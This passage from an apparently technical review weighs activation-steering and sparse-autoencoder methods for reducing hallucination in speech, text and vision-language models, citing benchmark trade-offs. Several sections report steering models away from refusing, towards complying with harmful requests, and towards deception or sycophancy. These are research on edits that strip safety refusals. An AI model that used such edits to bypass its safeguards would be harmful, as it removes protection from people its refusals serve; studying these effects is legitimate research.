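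*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Whisper small. The researchers used a simple classifier to find the 100 features that best predicted false detections of speech. They then lowered the features associated with false detections and raised those associated with correct ones, each by an amount α.

With α = 1, Whisper's average rate of false detections on three sets of non-speech recordings fell from 0.37 to 0.11. The word error rate on real speech, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without any steering raised it to 5.2%, a quarter of that increase. With α = 3, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%, which made Whisper useless for transcription.

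*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), by the same group, tests a similar edit on more data. In the table below, the hallucination rate is the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper's own filters let through as speech. The English column shows word errors on LibriSpeech test-clean, a set of clear recordings. The Chinese column shows character errors on AISHELL-1.

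| Model and edit | Hallucination rate (%) | English error (%) | Chinese error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, no edit | 72.6 | 3.50 | 26.98 |
| Whisper small, last layer edited | 14.1 | 4.45 | 92.98 |
| Whisper large-v3, no edit | 86.9 | 2.11 | 10.54 |
| Whisper large-v3, last layer edited | 29.0 | 2.38 | 39.27 |
| Whisper large-v3, two layers edited | 27.3 | 3.70 | 66.24 |

Testing the edit only on English would have missed most of the damage. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder partly caused it, because its training data contained no Chinese speech. Their program replaces the activation with the autoencoder's edited copy, so anything the copy leaves out is lost. In Whisper small, using the copy without steering raised the Chinese error rate to 36%, averaged over layers. The copying therefore accounts for some of the damage, but steering evidently added much more.

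The two-layer edit was a poor trade-off because it lowered the hallucination rate by less than two points compared with editing the last layer alone, and it raised the error rate in both languages.

### Acting only when an error is likely

An edit can harm answers that were already correct. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by making the edit only when a signal computed from the model's activations suggests that it is needed. Sadeghi and Becker's probe worked this way and prevented most of the loss of correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B.

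A gate of this kind reduces how often the damage occurs, but it does nothing about the size of the damage when the edit runs. The expected loss on questions that need no correction is

share of those questions edited × average loss when edited

If the edit lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points and the gate applies it to 5% of harmless questions, accuracy across all harmless questions falls by two points. It falls by 20 points if the gate applies the edit to half of them.

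In Luo and colleagues' tests, CAST did about as badly as the second case. The model averaged 59.6 on the four unrelated benchmarks without an edit, 38.9 with CAST and 20.3 with contrastive activation addition, which edits every input. If the two edits were equally harmful when they ran, CAST's loss is consistent with a gate that opened on about half of the benchmark questions. CAST also raised the TruthfulQA score by only 12 points, so its gate may have stayed closed on many questions where the edit would have helped.

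SADI, which adapts the edit to each input, scored within a point of contrastive activation addition on TruthfulQA and averaged 45.4 on the other benchmarks. That is still a loss of about a quarter, but in these tests it was a much better tradeoff than the fixed vector's.

Signal quality therefore matters more than the decision to use a gate. Confident errors are the hardest case because the activations may give little sign that the answer is wrong, and then the gate stays closed and the error remains.

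### Protecting the model's attention

Luo and colleagues argue that much of the damage from query steering comes from attention moving to the wrong tokens. In one of their examples, a mathematics problem states the price of a pizza. After they steered the model towards seeking power, it made a new error, contradicting the prompt by replying that "the cost of the pizza is not provided".

Query steering makes the mechanism fairly easy to analyse. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying the current query q by that token's key k and dividing by a constant:

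score = q·k / √m

Adding λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength, changes a token's score by λ(r·k)/√m, where k is the token's key and m is the number of entries in the query. If every token's score changes by the same amount, attention stays the same, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Attention shifts between two tokens when r has a nonzero dot product with the difference between their keys.

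Suppose an attention head scores the price at 2 and a filler word at 0, which gives the price 88% of the attention shared between them. An edit that adds 1 to both scores doesn't change this split, but one that lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the filler word's by 1 makes it equal.

On ordinary tasks with prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention on average. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and stronger steering moved more.

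Preventing all movement of attention doesn't work, because query steering has no other way to influence the model. When Luo and colleagues removed the main directions in which keys differ, the steering effect largely disappeared, even when these directions covered only 20% of the variation. Their method, SKOP, is more selective:

1. Run the unedited model on a sample of ordinary tasks and identify the focus and tail tokens for each attention head.
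2. Find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared differences between focus keys and tail keys.
3. Remove the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions.
4. Do this only in the 20% of heads where the vector would move the most attention from focus to tail, and use the original vector in the others.

Attention can still shift among the focus tokens. Luo and colleagues think most of the remaining steering effect comes from these shifts, but they haven't tested this directly.

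SKOP scored 65.9 on TruthfulQA, almost the same as the 66.1 for ordinary query steering. It lost about 7% of the average score on the unrelated benchmarks, compared with 55% for query steering. The two edits differ only in the part that moves attention away from the focus tokens, so this is good evidence that the shift in attention causes most of the loss. As few as 250 sample tasks recovered much of the lost performance, and samples from a single subject worked about as well as a mixture.

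SKOP scores about ten points below SADI on TruthfulQA, and it still lowered the GSM8K score from 75.2 to 66.6. The method applies to edits of queries. Edits to the residual stream are harder to handle because they change the queries, keys and values together, and Luo and colleagues leave them for later work.

Attention matters even more when a prompt contains long documents. In another test, Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its response in quotation marks while it looked up a value hidden in up to 16,000 tokens of text. At the longest length, the model found the right value 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. Although the test covers only one model and one formatting task, the 25-point loss with query steering suggests that combining steering with search results is risky, because the edited model may fail to find the answer in them.

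### Choosing the least disturbing edit

Another remedy deals directly with overlapping directions. Many different edits raise the component along v by the same amount, but some disturb other features less. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes COAST, a method that searches for the edit that disturbs other features least.

If h is the original activation and x the edited one, the change along another feature's direction f is f·(x − h). Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the average of

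(f·(x − h))²

over all the other features. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so in practice they use recorded activations from ordinary text in place of f. A change then counts as costly if it lies along directions in which ordinary activations are large.

For example, if changing the second entry of an activation does four times as much damage as changing the first by the same amount, the damage from a push (a, b) is a² + 4b². Pushing 0.5 along v = (0.8, 0.6) adds (0.4, 0.3) and causes damage of 0.52. Adding (0.55, 0.10) also raises the component along v by 0.5, but causes damage of only 0.34. COAST solves a similar problem with thousands of entries and also requires the activation to keep its original length. When changes in all directions are equally damaging, the solution is to rotate the activation towards v, a method called Slerp.

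Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on removing refusals, not on factual errors. They steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and measured accuracy on 100-question versions of six benchmarks. When they simply added a vector, Gemma 2 9B lost 10–20% of its performance by the time 30–40% of the attempts succeeded. COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than simple addition at the same success rate.

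Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length, because plain rotation (Slerp) did nearly as well. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST and Slerp differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points in accuracy and 2.1 points in success rate, and Slerp was more accurate in two of the four models. COAST slows generation by only 0.9–4% compared with the unedited model, but these results give little reason to prefer it to Slerp.

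The measure of damage may also be less informative than it appears. In Qwen2.5 14B, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on every benchmark. But they varied the strength of the edit, and a stronger edit usually both raises the calculated damage and lowers accuracy. The strength of the edit alone might therefore have predicted the accuracy losses about as well.

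An edit that minimises a geometric measure of disturbance could also lose some of its intended effect, and only a test on factual questions would show whether it does. COAST shifts the push away from directions in which activations are large. A similar shift separates a probe's direction from the difference of means, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the probe's direction was much the worse of the two at steering models towards truthful answers.

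### Training the edit into the weights

A developer who can change the weights has another option, which is to train the model to make the edit itself. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, did this with a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. CASAL has three stages:

1. **Sort the questions.** The model answers each question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known, and if at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. Yang and colleagues discard the rest.
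2. **Set targets.** They record the activation at the last token of each question and compute the difference of means between unknown and known questions. For an unknown question, the target is the original activation plus a multiple of this difference. For a known question, the target is a push in the opposite direction.
3. **Train one layer.** They start from the layer's original weights and adjust them to make its output as close as possible to the targets. The new weights then replace the old ones, and the model needs no further edits when it runs.

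A fixed vector pushes every question in the same direction. CASAL trains a layer to push known and unknown questions in opposite directions, so the layer must learn to tell them apart using the activations it receives. In effect, the same layer acts as both the gate and the edit.

The table shows results on questions that Yang and colleagues did not use for training. The hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

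| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unknown: hallucination rate (%) | Known: declined (%) | Known: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 50.7 | 7.9 | 95.8 |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 32.4 | 11.7 | 90.1 |
| PopQA, original model | 74.4 | 18.2 | 91.1 |
| PopQA, CASAL | 23.4 | 19.1 | 84.3 |

Hallucinations fell substantially, especially on PopQA, though the version published at ICLR in 2026 gives a smaller overall reduction of about 30–40%. The model also became six to seven percentage points less accurate on questions it had known the answers to.

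The real loss may be larger. The original model's accuracy and the share of known questions it declined to answer add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figure probably counts only the questions it answered. If so, the share of all known TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of people's questions the model can already answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions like those in TriviaQA and can answer half of them correctly. CASAL would remove about 92 wrong answers from the half it can't answer and lose at least 29 right answers from the half it can. If the model can answer 900 of the 1,000, CASAL would remove only about 18 wrong answers and lose at least 52 right ones.

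The hallucination rate may also leave out false claims made within abstentions. Yang and colleagues print ten replies from the trained model to a question about the religion of a Father Jean Bernard. The model declines to answer in all ten, but in four it goes on to mention other people with similar names, and the names vary from one reply to the next. Some of these people may be invented, and a grader that checked only whether the model abstained would miss them.

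CASAL had no measurable effect on general ability. Accuracy stayed at 68.0% on MMLU and went from 77.5% to 77.0% on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. This contrasts sharply with the results of the fixed edits that Luo and colleagues tested on the same model, although those edits used much more aggressive settings.

Yang and colleagues also tested CASAL at different layers against contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed vector. Both methods reduced hallucinations, but adding the fixed vector at layer 30 cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to 10%. That is the worst case for the fixed vector, and a developer would have no reason to choose layer 30, because both methods reduced hallucinations most between layers 10 and 20.

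CASAL's main advantage over other ways of retraining the model is that it needs less data and computation. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat standard methods that used 12,800, and it needed about a thirtieth of the computation per token. With full training data, the results were closer. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave a hallucination rate of 24.0% and an accuracy of 85.7% on known questions, almost the same as CASAL's results.

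The main comparisons don't include a prompt that tells the model it may say "I don't know". Models responded very differently to such a prompt in Zong and colleagues' experiment, so it would be hard for CASAL to beat on some models and easy on others.

The evidence that CASAL works beyond its training dataset is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report that training on TriviaQA lowered the hallucination rate on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the paper lists the same hallucination rate and accuracy for the original model on both datasets, and another table gives a different accuracy for that model on EntityQA. The 50.7% figure may therefore be a copying error, and if so, the size of the improvement is unknown.

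Training also did better than run-time edits in speech recognition. The later Whisper study by Aparin and colleagues cites results for Calm-Whisper, which retrains a few attention heads in Whisper large-v3. Calm-Whisper reduced the hallucination rate on a set of city noises from 96.0% to 15.5%, with almost no change in English word errors. The best edit with a sparse autoencoder reached a hallucination rate of 19.9% and raised the error rate on clear speech from 2.1% to 3.7%.

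### Truthfulness and safety refusals

A chat model should refuse harmful requests even when it knows the answer. Editing it to admit ignorance more often might also make it refuse harmless requests, and editing it to answer more readily might weaken its refusals of harmful ones. Both side effects are plausible because "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" are both ways of declining, and the internal directions that represent them may overlap.

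The main tests of SKOP and CASAL measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and conversation, but not how the edited model responds to harmful requests. A model could score well on these tests even if the edit had greatly changed its refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the reverse case by steering models away from refusing and measuring their accuracy on TruthfulQA and other benchmarks. In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on TruthfulQA and the other five benchmarks fell as the collateral damage increased. This looks like general damage and doesn't point to a particular link between refusal and truthfulness. A developer who steers a chat model towards truthful answers would have to measure its refusals separately.

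## Where do internal edits fail to carry over?

Most experiments so far tested an edit on questions much like the ones used to build it, but a developer can't count on users asking similar questions. Someone might build a direction from English multiple-choice questions and then use it in a chatbot that writes long medical answers in Spanish. A change in format, subject or language could weaken the edit or even reverse its effect.

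Directions for a general tendency, such as agreeing with the user, often keep part of their effect in a new setting. Directions for reducing hallucination have had more mixed results, and researchers have tested them in fewer settings.

### From multiple choice to free text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, so researchers often use them to compute a direction and choose its strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested whether edits chosen this way still work when the model writes its own answers. Raj applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, covering seven behaviours that included hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks).

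To limit side effects, Raj allowed each edit to lower accuracy by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). Within that limit, Raj chose the edit strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, then tested the edit on new questions without further changes.

On new multiple-choice questions, the edits shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, nearly the same as the 12.5 on the questions used for tuning. Staying within the accuracy limit was harder. With a limit of 1 point, Raj found no usable edit in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 edits both worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits did both.

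Edits that met the 3-point limit during tuning still lowered accuracy on another task, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, by 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the loss was statistically significant for 14 of the 56 edits.

For the free-text test, Raj kept the settings chosen under the 3-point limit and gave each model 24 prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol graded each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without being shown which model or edit had produced it.

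| Behaviour | Steered away | No edit | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy scores followed the intended order, but editing in either direction raised the hallucination score by about the same amount. The edit meant to make the models more accurate therefore seems to have made them slightly worse. An increase of 0.22 on 24 prompts could be chance, and Raj did not check the grader against human ratings. Still, the result shows no sign of the improvement a developer would expect from the multiple-choice scores.

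The change of format seems to matter more here than the change of questions. Raj also tested the hallucination edits on 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions that had not been used to build the edits. Seven of the eight edits moved the models in the intended direction, by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points. Two-option questions only require the model to recognise the right answer, whereas in free text a model steered away from one false claim may invent another.

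Some free-text responses also ran on too long, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't reveal. Raj compared responses in sets of three, one for each column of the table. In 12 of 288 sets, at least one response hadn't finished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven when it was steered away from refusing and five when it was steered towards hallucinating. Raj didn't grade these sets, so the scores omit some of the edits' worst results.

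An edit built from short answers can still work in longer text. In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 yes-or-no questions to LLaVA-1.6 about whether an object was in a picture. They then amplified the sparse autoencoder feature most associated with correct answers while the model described other pictures. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 31.2% to 21.4%.

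On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, the same edit raised accuracy by less than half a point. The edit therefore helped most in a format it wasn't built from. This may be because a description doesn't have to mention any particular object, so the model can avoid an error by leaving the object out. When asked for an author's birthplace, the model can leave out the answer only by abstaining.

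### From one behaviour to another

A method that steers one behaviour well may do little for another. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used the same method and layer to compute directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each edit with a prompt that told the model who or what to be. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

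| Behaviours | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a tendency the model already has but works poorly when a behaviour depends on knowledge. The weights did contain the knowledge, since the same model scored 89.1 for public figures with a prompt, but the edit failed to bring it out.

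That failure is consistent with how a fixed vector works. The same vector can make every answer more cheerful, but it can't favour "Canberra" when the question is about Australia and "Ottawa" when it is about Canada. To correct facts in general, the edit would have to help the model retrieve the fact each question calls for.

The study supports this only indirectly, because the grader judged how well a response imitated Marie Curie, including her manner of speaking, not whether its facts were right. The line between traits and knowledge is also less clear than it appears in the table. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength in a separate experiment, character types reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order above. Public figures scored lowest both times.

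Steering strength mattered for nearly all the behaviours. As Bas and Novak raised it from 1 to 20, the behaviour usually grew stronger up to a low or moderate setting and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 across all the steered responses, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting in the two models they tested.

Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to steer, with scores more than 60 points higher than with prompting. But this edit, like Heyman and Vandeputte's, made the model hallucinate more, and steering that works in one direction can fail in the other. Raj, for example, was able to weaken refusals by steering but not to strengthen them.

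Bas and Novak tested whether the gap between a direction's positive and negative examples predicts how well the direction works, and found almost no correlation (−0.05). For their vegan persona, using more examples helped more than finding examples that were further apart, because it allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

Geometry is also a poor predictor of side effects on other behaviours. Raj made 1,176 measurements of one behaviour while steering another. The angle between the two behaviours' directions correlated weakly with whether the measured behaviour rose or fell (0.29) and hardly at all with how much it changed (0.04).

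### From one subject to another

Ferrando and colleagues chose their known-entity and unknown-entity features because they worked across players, films, cities and songs. Similar features might therefore work for other subjects, such as diseases. A small hackathon project tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and published the results in a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

The team asked the model two questions about each disease in a medical database. They counted a disease as known if both answers were acceptable and as unknown if neither was, which gave 1,170 known diseases and 1,385 unknown ones. No feature cleanly separated the two groups. Invented diseases were easier to spot because features related to needing clarification stood out more.

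In another test, the team showed the model a medical exam question with a student's answer and asked whether the student was right. Classifiers trained on the features predicted the model's hallucinations with about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Steering changed the hallucination rate erratically. With one feature, labelled as medical imaging techniques, the best strength lowered the rate from 26% to about 20%, but other strengths raised it to as much as 75%. Steering a feature that seemed more relevant, about not recommending medical interventions, only made the model hallucinate more.

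The six-point gain may be chance. The project's test set had 406 questions, so a rate of 26% has a margin of error of about four points, and the team had tried several strengths. The failure to find a clean feature is not strong evidence against transfer, because the project used a larger model than Ferrando and colleagues' main one, a different sparse autoencoder and only one layer, as well as a different subject. The team also suggests that a larger model knows a little about more diseases, which would make known and unknown diseases harder to separate.

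Raj's sycophancy tests isolate the change of subject better. Raj computed directions from opinions about language-technology research and tested them on political opinions, then did the reverse. Of 16 edits, 14 shifted the model as intended on the new subject, nine of them clearly. Edits that had clearly worked on their original subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

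The losses varied widely. In Llama 3.1, an edit against sycophancy shifted the answers by 26 percentage points on research opinions and by 7 on political ones. In Mistral, the corresponding edit shifted the answers by about 4 points on research opinions and made them slightly more sycophantic on political ones.

### From one conflict between sources to another

A model with a document in its prompt can answer from the document or from what it learned in training. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for one direction that controls this choice. They gave models questions alone, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the same questions after a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." The direction is the average last-token activation for the questions alone minus the average for the questions with false statements.

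They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own in five wordings but got wrong after reading the false statement. A positive edit moves the model towards answering from memory, and a negative one moves it towards answering from the document.

The table shows how well a direction from one dataset, NQ-Swap, worked on four others in Llama 3.1 8B. Figures are percentages of answers that matched the intended source.

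| Dataset | Memory: no edit | Memory: edit | Document: no edit | Document: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 | 75.4 | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 | 38.9 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

All eight changes went the intended way, which few other directions in this literature have achieved across so many datasets. But the gain for memory ranges from three points on CounterFact to 68 on ParaConflict, so success on one dataset doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect on another.

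The direction built from conflicting passages may partly track whether the prompt contains a passage. Lou and colleagues built comparison directions from passages that agreed with the right answer or were irrelevant. On ParaConflict, these raised the share of answers based on memory from about 16% to 73–74%, compared with 87% for the conflicting-passage direction.

Lou and colleagues also applied the push towards the prompt to search results, long conversations and lists of instructions. Llama's largest gain was on RGB, a test that supplies deliberately false documents and gives the model credit for following them. Its score rose from 62% to 82%, which means it followed false documents more often. Its gains on six other benchmarks were between 0.4 and 4.7 points.

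An edit like this can reduce false answers only if something else determines which source to trust. A search result newer than the model's training data is probably right, but the model's memory may be better than a document from an unreliable site.

The edit also loses correct answers when there is no conflict. On questions without a misleading passage, all of which the unedited model had answered correctly, pushing the model towards the document lost 8% to 15% of the correct answers. Pushing it towards memory lost 2% to 19%, although memory was the only source available.

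### From one model to another

Lou and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of their four models, as most researchers do. Two models trained separately need not arrange their activations in the same way. The 200th activation may be associated with formal writing in one model and with place names in another, and the models may not even have the same number of activations.

The best layers also differ between models. Raj found them 35–52% of the way up the stack in the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way up in Qwen2.5.

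Hua, He and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report moving directions between models. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* describes their method, SSL, which is for models that read images. In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, they found one feature associated with objects that were in a picture and another associated with invented objects. SSL adds the direction of the first feature at the image tokens and subtracts the direction of the second at the tokens the model has already written. They then used the same two directions in two other models.

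| Model | Descriptions with an invented object: no edit (%) | With SSL (%) | Invented objects among all mentioned: no edit (%) | With SSL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (source of the directions) | 29.6 | 25.2 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4 | 41.1 | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4 | 38.5 | 13.1 | 11.5 |

The share of descriptions with an invented object fell by 15–17% of its original value in all three models. The average description length stayed about the same in the two LLaVA models and grew in InstructBLIP, so shorter descriptions don't explain the improvement.

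Surprisingly, the directions worked as well in the other models as in the one they came from. Perhaps the three models share more structure than expected, or perhaps adding a moderately sized vector at the image tokens helps whatever its exact direction. The main results compare SSL with decoding methods, which doesn't separate these explanations. Adding a random direction of the same length at the same tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP would separate them.

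Park and colleagues make a more modest claim for SAVE. They trained a new sparse autoencoder for each model and searched for the feature again, so they transferred the method rather than the direction. The share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 34.2% to 28.0% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 40.0% to 20.2% in Qwen2-VL. For a developer with access to the model, repeating the search takes more work than reusing a direction but relies on fewer assumptions.

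Amplifying a useful feature may work better than suppressing a harmful one. In LLaVA-1.6, Park and colleagues reduced the hallucination rate from 31.2% to 21.4% by amplifying the feature for correct answers. Steering with the hallucination feature instead reduced it only to 29.8%, and using both reduced it to 27.4%.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* that amplification should also transfer better between models. They tested RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write chest X-ray reports. In each model, they switched off one feature at a time and counted the errors in the reports. They marked a feature for suppression if errors fell and for boosting if errors rose. The final edit sets the features marked for suppression to zero and doubles those marked for boosting.

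Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the models' lists of features to boost and suppress by the kinds of error the features affected, such as false findings or wrong locations. On a scale where 1 means identical, the boost lists scored 0.65 to 0.75 and the suppress lists 0.41 to 0.58. They infer that models get reports right in shared ways but hallucinate in their own ways.

This is still a prediction about transfer, because the paper never tests one model's features in another. With only four kinds of error to compare, two features can also look alike without doing the same thing inside the model. The paper claims the confidence intervals for the two kinds of list never overlap, but on this scale they do for RadVLM and CheXOne (0.56–0.94 for boosting and 0.45–0.71 for suppressing). SSL can't settle the question because it adds one direction and subtracts the other at the same time.

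### From one language to another

The Whisper edits that Aparin and colleagues tested did little harm to English transcripts but made the Chinese ones nearly useless. In text models, researchers have mostly tested whether steering can change preferences or style across languages, not whether it corrects errors.

A model may answer the same question differently in different languages. For example, it may name one of a person's two nationalities in English and the other in Bulgarian. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Manev built the steering directions from pairs of answers, one preferred in English and the other in the target language, and tried three ways of pairing the answers for each language.

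Steering brought the answers closer to the target language in eight of the nine cases. But Manev had to search 48 layers and 15 strengths for the right settings, which differed between languages. German and Spanish needed strong steering in late layers, while Bulgarian needed weaker steering, sometimes in earlier layers. Instructing the model to answer from the perspective of a speaker of the language also worked in eight of the nine cases. Manev rates this instruction the best method overall, partly because steering risked damaging the model's other knowledge.

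Style seems to carry over more easily. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports tests in which a direction from one language steered a model writing in another. The average rate of the target style rose in 23 of 24 combinations of model and language, and the overall rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%.

Neither experiment shows what would happen to a truthfulness direction. A direction computed from English answers could depend partly on English habits, such as starting a correction with "No", and lose that part of its effect in other languages.

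*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) makes a direct test possible by providing professional translations of TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Without steering, the truthfulness of the 12 models it tested varied less between languages than the researchers had expected. A researcher could compute a direction from some of the English questions and apply it while a model answers the Basque versions of the others. Written answers graded by a language model would be a better measure than multiple-choice scores, because the study found that such grades agreed more closely with human ratings.

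### Long answers and reasoning models

The X-ray reports are the closest thing to a test on long answers, because they can run to 512 tokens and contain many separate claims. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted the errors in RadVLM's reports on 3,314 images. The table shows the four kinds of error that the edit targeted.

| Error in RadVLM's reports | No edit | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
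| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |

The edited model missed fewer findings but made more errors in total. False findings, the closest match to hallucination here, increased by 21%. Yet the main score, GREEN, improved from 27.7% to 28.8%.

A report's GREEN score can improve even as its false statements increase, because GREEN divides correct findings by the total of correct findings and errors, and it counts missed findings as errors. Suppose a report has three correct findings and misses two, for a score of 3/5, or 60%. If an edit recovers one missing finding and adds a false one, the report has four correct findings and two errors, and its score rises to 4/6, or 67%.

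Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the extra false findings largely to repeated stock phrases and describe the change as more complete reporting. For a doctor, it means fewer overlooked problems but more false alarms. The researchers suggest that a user who can't accept the false alarms could choose a weaker edit.

With the same features and settings, the edit also worked on a second set of X-rays. Missing findings fell by 850 and total errors fell by 713, so the balance between benefit and harm was much better than on the first set.

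Internal edits have been tested even less on models that reason at length before answering. CheXOne can write out its reasoning before a report, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues turned this off to make the three models comparable. Vicentino steered a reasoning model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found that steering a single feature did not make it better at choosing which questions to decline.

The responses that never ended in Raj's experiment came from an ordinary chat model. Repeated edits could build up even further in long reasoning, where the program may apply them at thousands of tokens. An edit could also change the reasoning without changing the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but left them out of the reply, so an edit that only added more doubts to the reasoning might not increase abstentions. A test of such an edit would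 need to grade the final answers separately from the reasoning and count how many responses finish.
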